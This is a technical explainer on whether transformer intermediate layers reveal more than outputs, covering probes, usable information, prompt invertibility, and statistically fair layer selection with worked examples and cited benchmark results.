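# Do the intermediate layers of a transformer tell us more than its output? How to find out, and when it is worth the effort

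## What the layers hold, and what "beyond the output" can mean

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Each layer computes a vector, commonly of a few thousand numbers, at each token position. These vectors are the model's hidden states, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them.

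Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside such networks, relies heavily on these recordings. Researchers have searched them for grammar, facts, and signs of deception. Their findings usually state or imply that the hidden states reveal something the model's output does not. The loosest version of this claim is that the middle layers contain more information than the output, which is nearly a truism, for reasons that take a little mathematics to explain. A claim worth testing has to specify which output it refers to and what kind of reader is assumed.

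### One token's path through the model

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" (an invented example that treats each word as one token) and follow the last position. The model starts from a table with one vector per vocabulary item, and the row for "is" becomes the first hidden state, $h_0$. Each layer then makes two additions to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

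$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The first addition comes from attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key and a value vector for every position it may draw on. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to sum the values, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the hidden state. This is how information computed at "France" can reach the position of "is". In a decoder-only model, the design used for nearly all chatbots, a position can draw only on itself and the positions before it.

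The second addition comes from the feedforward block, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). At each position separately, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each block's output is added to the vector rather than replacing it, so the hidden state after layer $\ell$ equals the embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feedforward blocks so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. The formulas leave out a normalisation that rescales the input to each block.

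After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary item. The resulting scores are the logits. A softmax turns them into the next-token distribution, which *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives as

$$p(\cdot \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L(x))\big).$$

The software draws one token from this distribution, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the prompt and runs the process again.

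A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method also uses its internals. The most common white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from hidden states. To train one, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, stores the hidden states of one layer and fits the classifier to the labels, without changing the model. A linear probe only multiplies the hidden state by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. A probe's score means little without a baseline, a simpler method that the probe has to beat, such as a classifier that uses only the text.

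Many of these comparisons use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. An AUROC of 0.9 means the detector ranks nine out of ten such pairs correctly. AUROC does not measure how often the detector raises false alarms at a particular threshold.

### Three things that go by the name of output

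"The output" can mean the generated text, the next-token distribution or the last layer's hidden state. A result from comparing intermediate layers with one of these may not hold for another.

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to two questions, with probability 0.55 in one case and 0.99 in the other. The text is the same, but anyone who can see the output distribution can tell the cases apart and may have a decent guess at which answer is more likely to be wrong. If a researcher trains a probe on layer 15 to predict wrong answers and compares it only with predictions made from the text, the probe may add nothing to what the probability of "Yes" already shows.

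The full next-token distribution keeps most of the information in the last hidden state. The output matrix has far more rows than columns, so the full list of probabilities generally determines the normalised vector it came from, and mainly the vector's length is lost. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that, outside exceptional parameter settings, even different prompts produce different next-token distributions, and cites earlier work in which trained models often recovered the input text from the distribution alone. All of this requires the whole distribution. A service that returns only text, or the probabilities of a few top tokens, reveals much less.

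It is awkward to call the last hidden state an output, since only someone with white-box access can see it. A study that finds layer 15 better than layer 32 has measured what may be called the best-layer gain, which helps in choosing where to attach a probe. It has not shown that examining hidden states works better than examining the answer. That would require measuring the added value, meaning the improvement from hidden states over the best method that uses only the input and the final output.

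### Why a layer can hardly lose

Mutual information, written $I(Y;X)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, for a reader with unlimited data and computing power. The data-processing inequality is a basic theorem about it: no processing of $X$ can raise it. For any function $g$,

$$I(Y; g(X)) \le I(Y; X),$$

and the same holds if $g$ includes independent randomness, as the sampling of a token does.

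Now let $S$ be the input text, $H^{(\ell)}$ the hidden states of layer $\ell$ at all positions, and $O$ the output of that pass, under any of the three meanings. The layers above $\ell$ have nothing to work from except $H^{(\ell)}$. So for any property $Y$ whatever,

$$I(Y;S) \ \ge\ I(Y;H^{(\ell)}) \ \ge\ I(Y;O).$$

We know without running an experiment that an intermediate layer holds at least as much information as the output. For the same reason, an earlier layer holds at least as much as a later one, and the input text holds at least as much as any layer. By this measure the best place to look for anything is the prompt, so the measure doesn't help someone decide where to put a probe.

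The guarantee also applies only to all of a layer's positions together, whereas a typical study takes a single vector, often the one at the last token. Later layers bring in information from other positions, so the output can depend on information that the single vector lacks. In the example above, $h_0$ at the last position holds the word "is" and nothing about France. A vector from the middle of a prompt has no information from later tokens at any layer.

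*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that the vectors in BERT, an earlier transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, carry exactly the same information about syntax as the sentence itself. This holds if every sentence produces distinct vectors, which the paper treats as a mild assumption, and it is an uncomfortable conclusion for research that looked for syntax in BERT. The experiments showed that the amount of information a vector carries is a poor guide to how much a probe can extract. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how many bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained after reading BERT's vector, and after reading a fastText vector, which depends on the word alone and ignores its context. BERT should never do worse in theory, because its vector also identifies the word, but it did better in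 only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attributed BERT's worse results to training sets too small for the probe to learn the mapping, and concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract.

### Hidden states as a copy of the prompt

What Pimentel and colleagues assumed for BERT has since become a theorem for decoder-only models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that such a model almost surely maps different prompts to different hidden states at the last token. A map with this property is injective. The conditions matter:

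- the vocabulary and the context length are finite, and every block has at least one attention head;
- every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common activation function GELU satisfies;
- the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian;
- training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

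For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as a curve in a plane has no area. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts, such as those that make one attention head draw on the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one. Training does not make their states identical either, because a gradient step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

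To test the theorem on real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. They counted two states as identical if they were within one millionth of each other, and found no such pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from one layer's hidden states at every position. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until the resulting state matches, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average; trying candidates in random order took over an hour. They left to future work recovering the prompt from the final vector alone, which the theorem allows in principle.

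von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the analysis to each layer separately and was more explicit about where the idealisation stops. Weight clipping and low-precision training fall outside the proof, as do activation functions with a kink. Across Llama and Qwen models he found no collisions at full precision or with hidden activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Long prompts add a limit that is plain arithmetic. A hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000, the possible prompts outnumber those values once they run past roughly 3,900 tokens, so some of them must share a state. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and the limit may never bite on real text, but "almost surely" belongs to real numbers and computers do not use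 them.

The word "invertible" also has a looser sense. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformer components are not strictly invertible functions, but counts a model as invertible when someone can find an inverse in practice. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Injectivity guarantees that the recovery problem has a single right answer, but computing that answer is difficult. Anyone who stores hidden states for later analysis is therefore storing the users' prompts, and should protect them accordingly.

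Nikolaou and colleagues take the theorem as encouragement for probing, because it implies that when a probe fails, the information was not missing. That is right under their conditions. But the theorem also holds at initialisation, so the hidden states of an untrained network with random weights identify the prompt too. They therefore contain, in Shannon's sense, the sentiment of a review and the truth of a historical claim to whatever extent the prompt settles them. A successful probe is therefore not interesting merely because it shows that the information is present.

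### Usable information

What people want to know is whether a reader of limited means can get the property out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this a definition. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for example all linear classifiers. The family must allow a predictor to ignore its input. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the smallest average loss that any member of the family achieves:

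$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$, given $x$, assigns to the true answer $y$. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the drop in uncertainty compared with having no input at all:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

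If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, the data-processing inequality fails because computation can create usable information, which is why layers are worth studying. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. The ciphertext determines the plain text, so the two carry the same Shannon information about any label. But a language classifier gets almost nothing from the ciphertext and a good deal from the plain text, so decryption creates nearly all the information the classifier can use.

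A layer can do the same kind of work on a prompt or undo it, so the most readable layer may be in the middle. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how much of a layer's input a linear decoder could rebuild from its output in image networks, and compared each trained layer with a randomly initialised one of the same shape. Recoverability generally fell with depth, and the gap between trained and random layers varied by architecture. The comparison with a random layer is worth reusing because it separates the effect of training from the effect of the architecture.

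The definition also gives a precise form to "beyond the output". One could measure the usable information in a layer, measure it in the output and subtract. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead gives the reader the baseline $B$ in both cases and asks what the layer's representation $\phi(X)$ adds:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, \phi(X)).$$

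The two can give different results. If the output shows half the cases clearly and the layer shows the other half, subtraction gives about zero, while a reader with both does much better than a reader with either alone. The conditional form measures whether hidden states are worth having in addition to the output.

### A worked example with two bits

An invented toy model illustrates all of this. Its input is two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$. The property of interest is their exclusive-or, $y$, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise.

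A linear reader computes a score $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and compares it with a threshold. To get all four cases right, it would have to put $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ on one side of the threshold and $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ on the other. But the scores of each pair add up to the same sum, $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, so the two pairs cannot lie on opposite sides. The reader can get at most three of the four cases right, for instance by answering 1 whenever either bit is 1.

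Now let a feedforward block add the number $\max(0, a+b-1)$ to the residual stream. For bits, this equals the product $ab$. Since $y = a + b - 2ab$, the linear reader now predicts $y$ with 100% accuracy. The block adds no information beyond the two bits, but it computes a product that the linear reader could not.

Suppose also that the last layer cancels the product, leaving $a$ and $b$, and that the model prints "1" with probability 0.95 for the input $(1,1)$, 0.90 for $(1,0)$, 0.10 for $(0,1)$ and 0.05 for $(0,0)$.

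| What the reader sees | Best linear reader | Best reader of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Input: $a$, $b$ | 75% | 100% |
| Middle layer: $a$, $b$, $ab$ | 100% | 100% |
| Last hidden state: $a$, $b$ | 75% | 100% |
| Probability of "1" | 75% | 100% |
| The printed token | 50% | 50% |

The middle layer holds information that cannot be recovered from the printed token. The output distribution and the last hidden state also contain this information, but the middle layer makes it easier to read. That advantage depends on the format in which the output is given. A linear reader reaches 100% if it receives the logarithms of the probabilities of "1" and "0" as two separate numbers, because their sum is higher in the two cases where $y = 1$. A weak black-box baseline may therefore only need its inputs in a different form, such as log probabilities instead of probabilities.

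The choice of score also matters. The linear reader gets 75% of the raw cases right, but its usable information about $y$ is zero, measured by the loss in the definition above with logistic regression as the family. This is because answering "one half" every time gives the lowest average loss. Two papers could therefore study the same layer and correctly report different results, one finding accuracy well above chance and the other finding no usable information. Once the product is available, the usable information rises to one bit.

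### Five claims, and the test for each

Suppose a team announces that layer 20 of its model "knows" when a user's question rests on a false premise. The team could be making any of five claims.

"Beyond the output" may mean that the property is present in the intermediate layers. To check this, a team tests a probe on held-out examples, with controls to rule out that the probe used a shortcut or computed the property itself. Because of injectivity, a complex enough probe could in principle recover any property of the input, so the result is informative only if the team states how simple the probe was.

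"Beyond the output" may also mean that the property is easier to read at layer 20 than in the output. To test this, the team needs to specify which output it means, then fit the same family of readers to the layer and to that output, using the same examples. Comparing a linear probe on layer 20 with a person skimming the answers would not be a fair test, because the readers differ. A better test still is to give one reader both the layer and the output and see whether the layer adds anything.

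A third possibility is that the model uses the property in producing its answer. No probe can establish this because, as Barez and colleagues put it, a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Testing it requires an intervention, which means removing or replacing the suspected part of the hidden state, checking whether the answer changes in the expected way, and comparing the effect with that of equally large changes elsewhere.

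The team may also mean that a person can understand what layer 20 is doing. A direction in a 4,096-dimensional space can classify perfectly without anyone understanding what it represents. Barez and colleagues propose asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation, and measuring the difference in accuracy. They concede that such studies are slow and expensive, and that an explanation clear to a specialist may be unclear to others.

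Finally, the announcement may mean that reading layer 20 improves a task, such as flagging such questions before the chatbot answers them. To show that, the team needs to test the whole system on data like what it will process in use, and compare it with the best black-box alternative that uses similar resources.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. A detector can work very well using a by-product that the model never uses and nobody understands. A property that the model demonstrably uses may be no help to a monitor if the answer already reveals it.

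## Choosing the layer, and measuring its gain over the last one fairly

To test any of these claims, a team first has to pick a layer. The standard choice was long the last one. Many researchers now prefer middle layers and often get better results, but published gains over the last layer range from a slight loss to 16 points. A search over layers will show a gain even when all the layers are equally good.

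### Why the middle can be easier to read

The architecture is part of the reason. In the prompt about France, a middle layer's hidden state at the word "France" helps predict the next word, and attention in higher layers can also carry its contents to later positions. The last layer's hidden state is used only to predict the next word, because no layer follows it. Training therefore shapes that vector only to be a good input for the output matrix. If a review's overall sentiment matters little for the next token, the last layers may overwrite it or leave it in a form that is hard to recover with a linear probe.

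An experiment on an image model supports this. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed every layer of ViT-B, a small image classifier, before and after training it further on the data of interest. On images unlike those in the original training data, accuracy was highest at intermediate layers before the further training. Afterwards, it rose through to the last layer. The last layers seem to be suited to the task the model was last trained on, which for most language models is very different from the probe's task.

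Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, attribute the middle-layer peak to next-token prediction. They probed five kinds of image transformer, and in four of them accuracy rose up to the last layer. Accuracy peaked in the middle only in AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next word. This can't be the whole explanation, because Odonnat and colleagues later found middle-layer peaks in the other kinds of image model too, for instance on a dataset of quick drawings.

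The evidence on what each stage of a language model does is more tentative. Skean and colleagues found that the earliest layers of Pythia-410M, a small open model, settled quickly during training while the middle ones kept changing. They link this to Lad and colleagues' hypothesis that early layers mainly turn raw tokens into basic representations. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimated how many independent directions the hidden states vary in at each layer. The number often peaked in the middle and again near the output. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second the return of surface detail needed to choose a word. Earlier research on BERT found meaning in the upper layers, so a rule of thumb based on BERT may be wrong for a chatbot.

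### How much a middle layer gains

Skean and colleagues tested Pythia and Llama 3, which are decoder-only transformers, along with BERT, Mamba (a recurrent design without attention) and LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 adapted to read in both directions. They used each layer's vectors for 32 English tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts). Ten tasks were classification, nine asked how similar two sentences are, six were clustering, four were reranking and three asked whether two texts match. The best intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task, and its average gain ranged from 2 to 16 points depending on the model.

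Only the ten classification tasks involve training a classifier on the vectors. The other 22 compare the vectors directly, usually by the angle between them. A direction that carries nothing useful can distort such a comparison, whereas a trained classifier can learn to ignore it. A large gain on these 22 tasks is therefore useful to someone building a search engine, but it is weaker evidence of what a probe could extract.

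Odonnat and colleagues tested nine newer models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged each text's token vectors, leaving out special tokens such as the start marker, and fitted a logistic regression to these averages, using 8 to 16 examples per label. They also tested vectors from inside the layers, including the second normalisation output, which is the rescaled vector that a layer passes to its feedforward block. The table gives the accuracy at the last layer and the change in percentage points elsewhere.

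| Model | Last layer | Residual stream at 60% depth | Second normalisation at 60% depth | Best location found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
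| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

When most people talk about using a middle layer, they mean taking the residual stream at an earlier depth. Moving to 60% depth in this way gained half a point on average. Most of the total improvement came with the switch to the normalised vector.

That advantage may come partly from differences in scale. The benchmark prescribes logistic regression with a penalty on large weights and a limit of 100 iterations, and this classifier is sensitive to the scale of its inputs. In their image experiments, Odonnat and colleagues standardised every feature first, and the second normalisation was the best location in only 9% of cases. In their language experiments, they did not standardise the features, and it was the best location in eight of nine models. Standardising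 the residual stream too might remove some of the 2.0 to 3.5 points, and testing this takes one line of code.

The 60% rule also needs a test on new models, because Odonnat and colleagues derived it from the test scores of these nine and report no language results for any others. The best depth was about 70% for the Qwen3 models and about 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and 60% is the midpoint. The rule will probably hold up reasonably well, since a single depth shared by nine models is unlikely to overfit much. But without Qwen3 the same reasoning would have given 50%, so for a fourth family of models 60% is only a starting point for the search.

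A third set of results shows how much the gain depends on the tasks. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) compared the best and last layers of four models on five English classification tasks. In their scores, averaged over the tasks, the best layer beat the last by 3.5 points for Pythia-410M, 4.7 for Llama 3 8B, 7.1 for Gemma 2 2B and 14.8 for Qwen3 8B. For the same Qwen model, Odonnat and colleagues found no location that gained more than 4.1 points.

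The two studies roughly agree on the one task they share, classifying the sentiment of lines of poetry. Qwen3 8B scored 39.1% at the last layer and 43.3% at 60% depth in one study, and 37.3% at the last layer and 45.7% at the best layer in the other. The larger average comes mainly from tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, where the best layer beat the last by 23 points. The gain from using the best layer therefore depends on the task, pooling and reader as well as the model.

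### How a search produces a gain from nothing

Suppose that all 32 layers of a model are equally good, so that a probe on any of them has a true accuracy of 80%, and that the test set has 500 items. (The numbers are invented.) Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer will therefore score about 83.7%, while the last layer scores 80% on average. The team reports a best-layer gain of 3.7 points, and all of it is luck.

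Real layers give less than this because their scores are correlated. Neighbouring hidden states differ only by what one layer adds, and an ambiguous test item is hard at every depth. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The gain is then a little under 2 points with $\rho = 0.75$ and about 1.2 with $\rho = 0.9$. Even 1.2 points is nearly as large as the biggest gain in the residual-stream column above, although the figures in that column are averages over 24 tasks and so are much less noisy than one test of 500 items.

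A wider search makes the problem worse. Trying eight locations inside each of the 32 layers gives 256 candidates, and if their scores were independent, the best one would look 5 points better by chance. Small test sets also make it worse. The benchmark that Odonnat and colleagues used includes a Siswati news classification task with 80 items, where an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of 5 points.

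To avoid this, choose the layer on different data from those used to measure its gain:

1. Divide the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping near-duplicates and texts from the same source together.
2. Run the model once over each text and store the hidden states of every layer.
3. Fit the same kind of reader to every layer, including the last, with the same standardisation and the same effort spent on tuning.
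4. Choose the layer with the best validation score, averaged over several random splits of the training and validation data.
5. Score the chosen layer and the last layer once on the test set, and report the difference with its uncertainty.

If the layers are equally good, the expected difference in the fifth step is zero. When there are too few examples for three sets, you can use nested cross-validation instead. You hold out one part of the data, choose a layer using only the rest, score that layer on the held-out part, and repeat until every part has been held out once.

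The uncertainty in the gain should be calculated from the items on which the two layers disagree. In another invented case, the chosen layer is right and the last layer wrong on 40 of 500 test items, and the reverse is true on 25. The gain is 15 items, or 3 points. Its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{40+25}/500$, or 1.6 points, so a 95% interval runs from just below zero to just above 6. If a paper reported only "+3 points at layer 19", readers couldn't tell how weak this evidence is.

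It also helps to publish the validation scores for every layer. If accuracy rises steadily to a broad plateau between layers 14 and 22, any layer in that range will do. A spike at layer 19 that doesn't appear in the neighbouring layers is more likely to be noise, because the residual stream rarely differs so sharply from one layer to the next.

### Which token, or an average of all of them

A probe on a whole text needs a single input vector, which can be the last token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors, called mean pooling. In a decoder-only model, only the last token can draw on the whole text. Averaging is less sensitive to an odd final token, but it includes vectors from early tokens, which cannot draw on most of the text. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which mean pooling did worse than the last token for this reason. Odonnat and colleagues averaged throughout their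 main experiments, as did Ulanovski and colleagues, so the best depths they found are for averaged vectors and may be wrong for a probe on a single token.

The right token can also depend on the property. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and trained a small neural network on the hidden states to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that are false or unsupported. The last token of the prompt can't distinguish the ten answers, because its hidden state is identical for all of them. The last token of the answer comes after any rambling, repetition or change of subject at the end. Detection was consistently better from the last token of the answer's first sentence, which a simple rule can find. Earlier work had done best with the token that carries the answer itself, say "Paris", but finding that token automatically requires either the correct answer or a second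 model.

Each option tried multiplies the number of candidates. Testing four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 128 candidates, so a team should use validation data to choose the token and layer together.

### Can one choose a layer without labels?

Some measures describe how the vectors of a layer are arranged without using any labels, and one might hope that they point to the best layer. Skean and colleagues built theirs around matrix-based entropy. Put $N$ vectors from one layer into the rows of a matrix $Z$, and form $K = ZZ^\top$, which holds the dot product of every pair. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of order $\alpha$ is

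$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i \left( \frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(K)} \right)^{\alpha},$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(K)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, so that the fractions $p_i = \lambda_i/\mathrm{tr}(K)$ add up to one. They mostly used the limit $\alpha \to 1$, where the formula becomes the familiar $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. In an invented example with four equal shares the entropy is $\log 4$, as befits vectors spread evenly over four directions. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 0.17, and the exponential of that is about 1.2, so the vectors lie almost along a line.

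The rows can be the tokens of one prompt, which gives the prompt entropy, or the averaged vectors of many prompts, which gives the dataset entropy. Skean and colleagues also measured curvature, the average angle between successive steps from one token's vector to the next, and three scores, including DiME and LiDAR, for how little the vectors change when someone adds typing errors to the text. In Pythia-410M, all of these correlated strongly with task scores across layers, and DiME had the strongest correlation. In BERT, dataset entropy and LiDAR had the strongest correlations.

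A strong correlation across layers is of limited use for choosing a layer. Two quantities that both change smoothly with depth will often correlate, but their extremes may fall at different layers. The best measure also differed between the two models, so a user with a third model would not know which to trust.

Wang and colleagues tried using three such measures to choose a layer for hallucination detection. They picked the layer with the lowest curvature, the highest RankMe (nearly the entropy above, computed from the square roots of the eigenvalues), or the highest intrinsic dimension. They also tried three quantities that need labels: the validation loss from a single training run of the detector, and two measures of its gradients. None of the six worked consistently across models and datasets. Since validation loss was unreliable here, the recipe above could be too, which is a good reason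 to average over several splits and to choose by the score that will be reported.

They then proposed their own rule, based on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. To estimate it, they divide each vector's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In $d$ dimensions this ratio exceeds a value $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The rule scans the layers from the bottom and picks the first peak in the estimate, skipping any peak after which the estimate climbs steadily to a higher value within a fixed number of layers. Wang and colleagues report that this finds the best layer or one close to it. They designed the rule after looking at such curves, so the result would be more convincing if the rule also worked on other people's models and tasks.

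There is usually little need for a label-free rule to choose the layer. A probe needs labelled examples anyway, one pass through the model gives the vectors from every layer, and fitting 32 linear probes to stored vectors usually takes little compute. A label-free measure may be useful when there are too few labels to spare any for validation, or when the model trained on the vectors takes a lot of compute to train.

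### Combining layers

One can also give the classifier all the layers instead of choosing one. The simplest way is a weighted sum with one learned weight per layer. In a more elaborate method, Ulanovski and colleagues average each layer's vectors over the tokens and treat the layers as nodes in a network, each with four neighbours. Each node repeatedly updates its vector using those of its neighbours, and the classifier takes the pooled result as input. The language model stays unchanged. Averaged over five tasks and four models, this method beat the last layer by 33 points and the best single layer by 25.

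Those comparisons are probably unfair to single layers. Ulanovski and colleagues trained the combined reader on the full training set, but their single-layer scores seem to come from a handful of examples. On the poetry task, their 37.3% for the last layer of Qwen3 8B is close to the 39.1% that Odonnat and colleagues got with 8 to 16 examples per label. When Ulanovski and colleagues trained a small neural network on the last layer alone, it scored 68.7% on this task. This network scored higher than the best single layer in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. With Llama 3 8B, the combined reader was on average 28 points ahead of the plain last layer but only 4 ahead of the small network.

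So combining layers may well add something, but far less than the headline number. The comparison doesn't test the same small network on the best middle layer alone, so it can't show whether several layers are better than one good one. The weighted sum also did worse than the best single layer in all 20 cases. A weighted sum can put all its weight on that layer, so this must reflect how they trained or evaluated it rather than a limit of the method.

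### When the last layer is good enough

Across the nine models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the residual stream at 60% depth did worse than the last layer on 9 of the 24 tasks. Six of these tasks sort texts by topic, two involve legal documents and one involves sarcasm in Korean. The largest losses were 5.4 points on Italian legal cases and 4.7 on the topics of tweets. The 60% layer did at least 2 points better than the last layer on all eight sentiment tasks. This may be because a text's topic helps to predict almost every next word, so the last layer keeps it in an accessible form, while sentiment matters at fewer positions. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the pattern comes from one benchmark. Even with the normalised vector, the last layer still did better on Korean sarcasm, the topics of tweets and, narrowly, news in Tswana.

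The last layer is also a sensible default for a model fine-tuned on the probe's task, as with the image classifier above. Choosing a layer to imitate in distillation is a different problem, because the student has to learn from the vector rather than classify it.

For plain text classification, a model trained specifically to produce embeddings is the more serious competitor. With the second normalisation at 60% depth, Gemma 3 12B averaged 64.2% on the 24 tasks, up from 61.5% at its last layer. EmbeddingGemma, a lightweight embedding model derived from Gemma 3, averaged 64.4%, and Google's proprietary Gemini Embedding averaged 71.6%. On the sentiment of financial news, Gemma 3 12B scored 64.2% and EmbeddingGemma 86.5%, though Gemma 3 did much better on news in Tswana and Siswati. Someone who only wants good features for sorting documents should try an embedding model before searching through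 a chatbot's layers. The search makes more sense when the chatbot is already processing the text, so that its hidden states take almost no extra computation, or when the question is about the chatbot itself.

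## Training a probe and checking what its accuracy shows

Most teams start with a probe when the question is about the chatbot itself. Fitting one to stored hidden states is quick, but finding out why it scored well takes longer, because a probe can reach high accuracy without relying on anything the model has inferred.

### From labels to a score

If a team thinks layer 20 of its model represents whether a question rests on a false premise, it first needs a labeling rule that two people can apply separately with mostly the same results. It also has to make sure that the two classes don't differ in any other way. If contractors wrote the false-premise questions and the sound ones came from a search log, a probe could score well by detecting writing style. Writing the questions in pairs avoids much of this problem. For example, "In which year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" can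 be paired with the same question about the prize in Chemistry, which he never won.

The team then runs each question through the model in the chatbot's prompt format and stores the layer-20 vector of one token, such as the last. This gives $n$ vectors $h_i$ with labels $y_i$, where $y_i = +1$ if the question has a false premise and $y_i = -1$ if it is sound.

The next step is to divide the questions into training, validation and test sets. If the questions come from templates such as "In which year did X win Y?", a random division will put questions from the same template in both the training and the test set. A probe that only detects templates will then appear to detect false premises. All questions from one template should therefore go in the same set. If the probe has to work on new topics, all questions on one topic should also go in the same set.

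The standard probe is logistic regression. It assigns a question the probability $1/(1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)})$ of having a false premise, and training looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top h_i + b)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The second penalises large weights, and the team sets its strength $\lambda$ on the validation data. The penalty matters because hidden states have many dimensions. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, unless their vectors are affinely dependent. It could therefore reach 100% training accuracy even on random labels, so training accuracy is not evidence that the hidden states encode the label.

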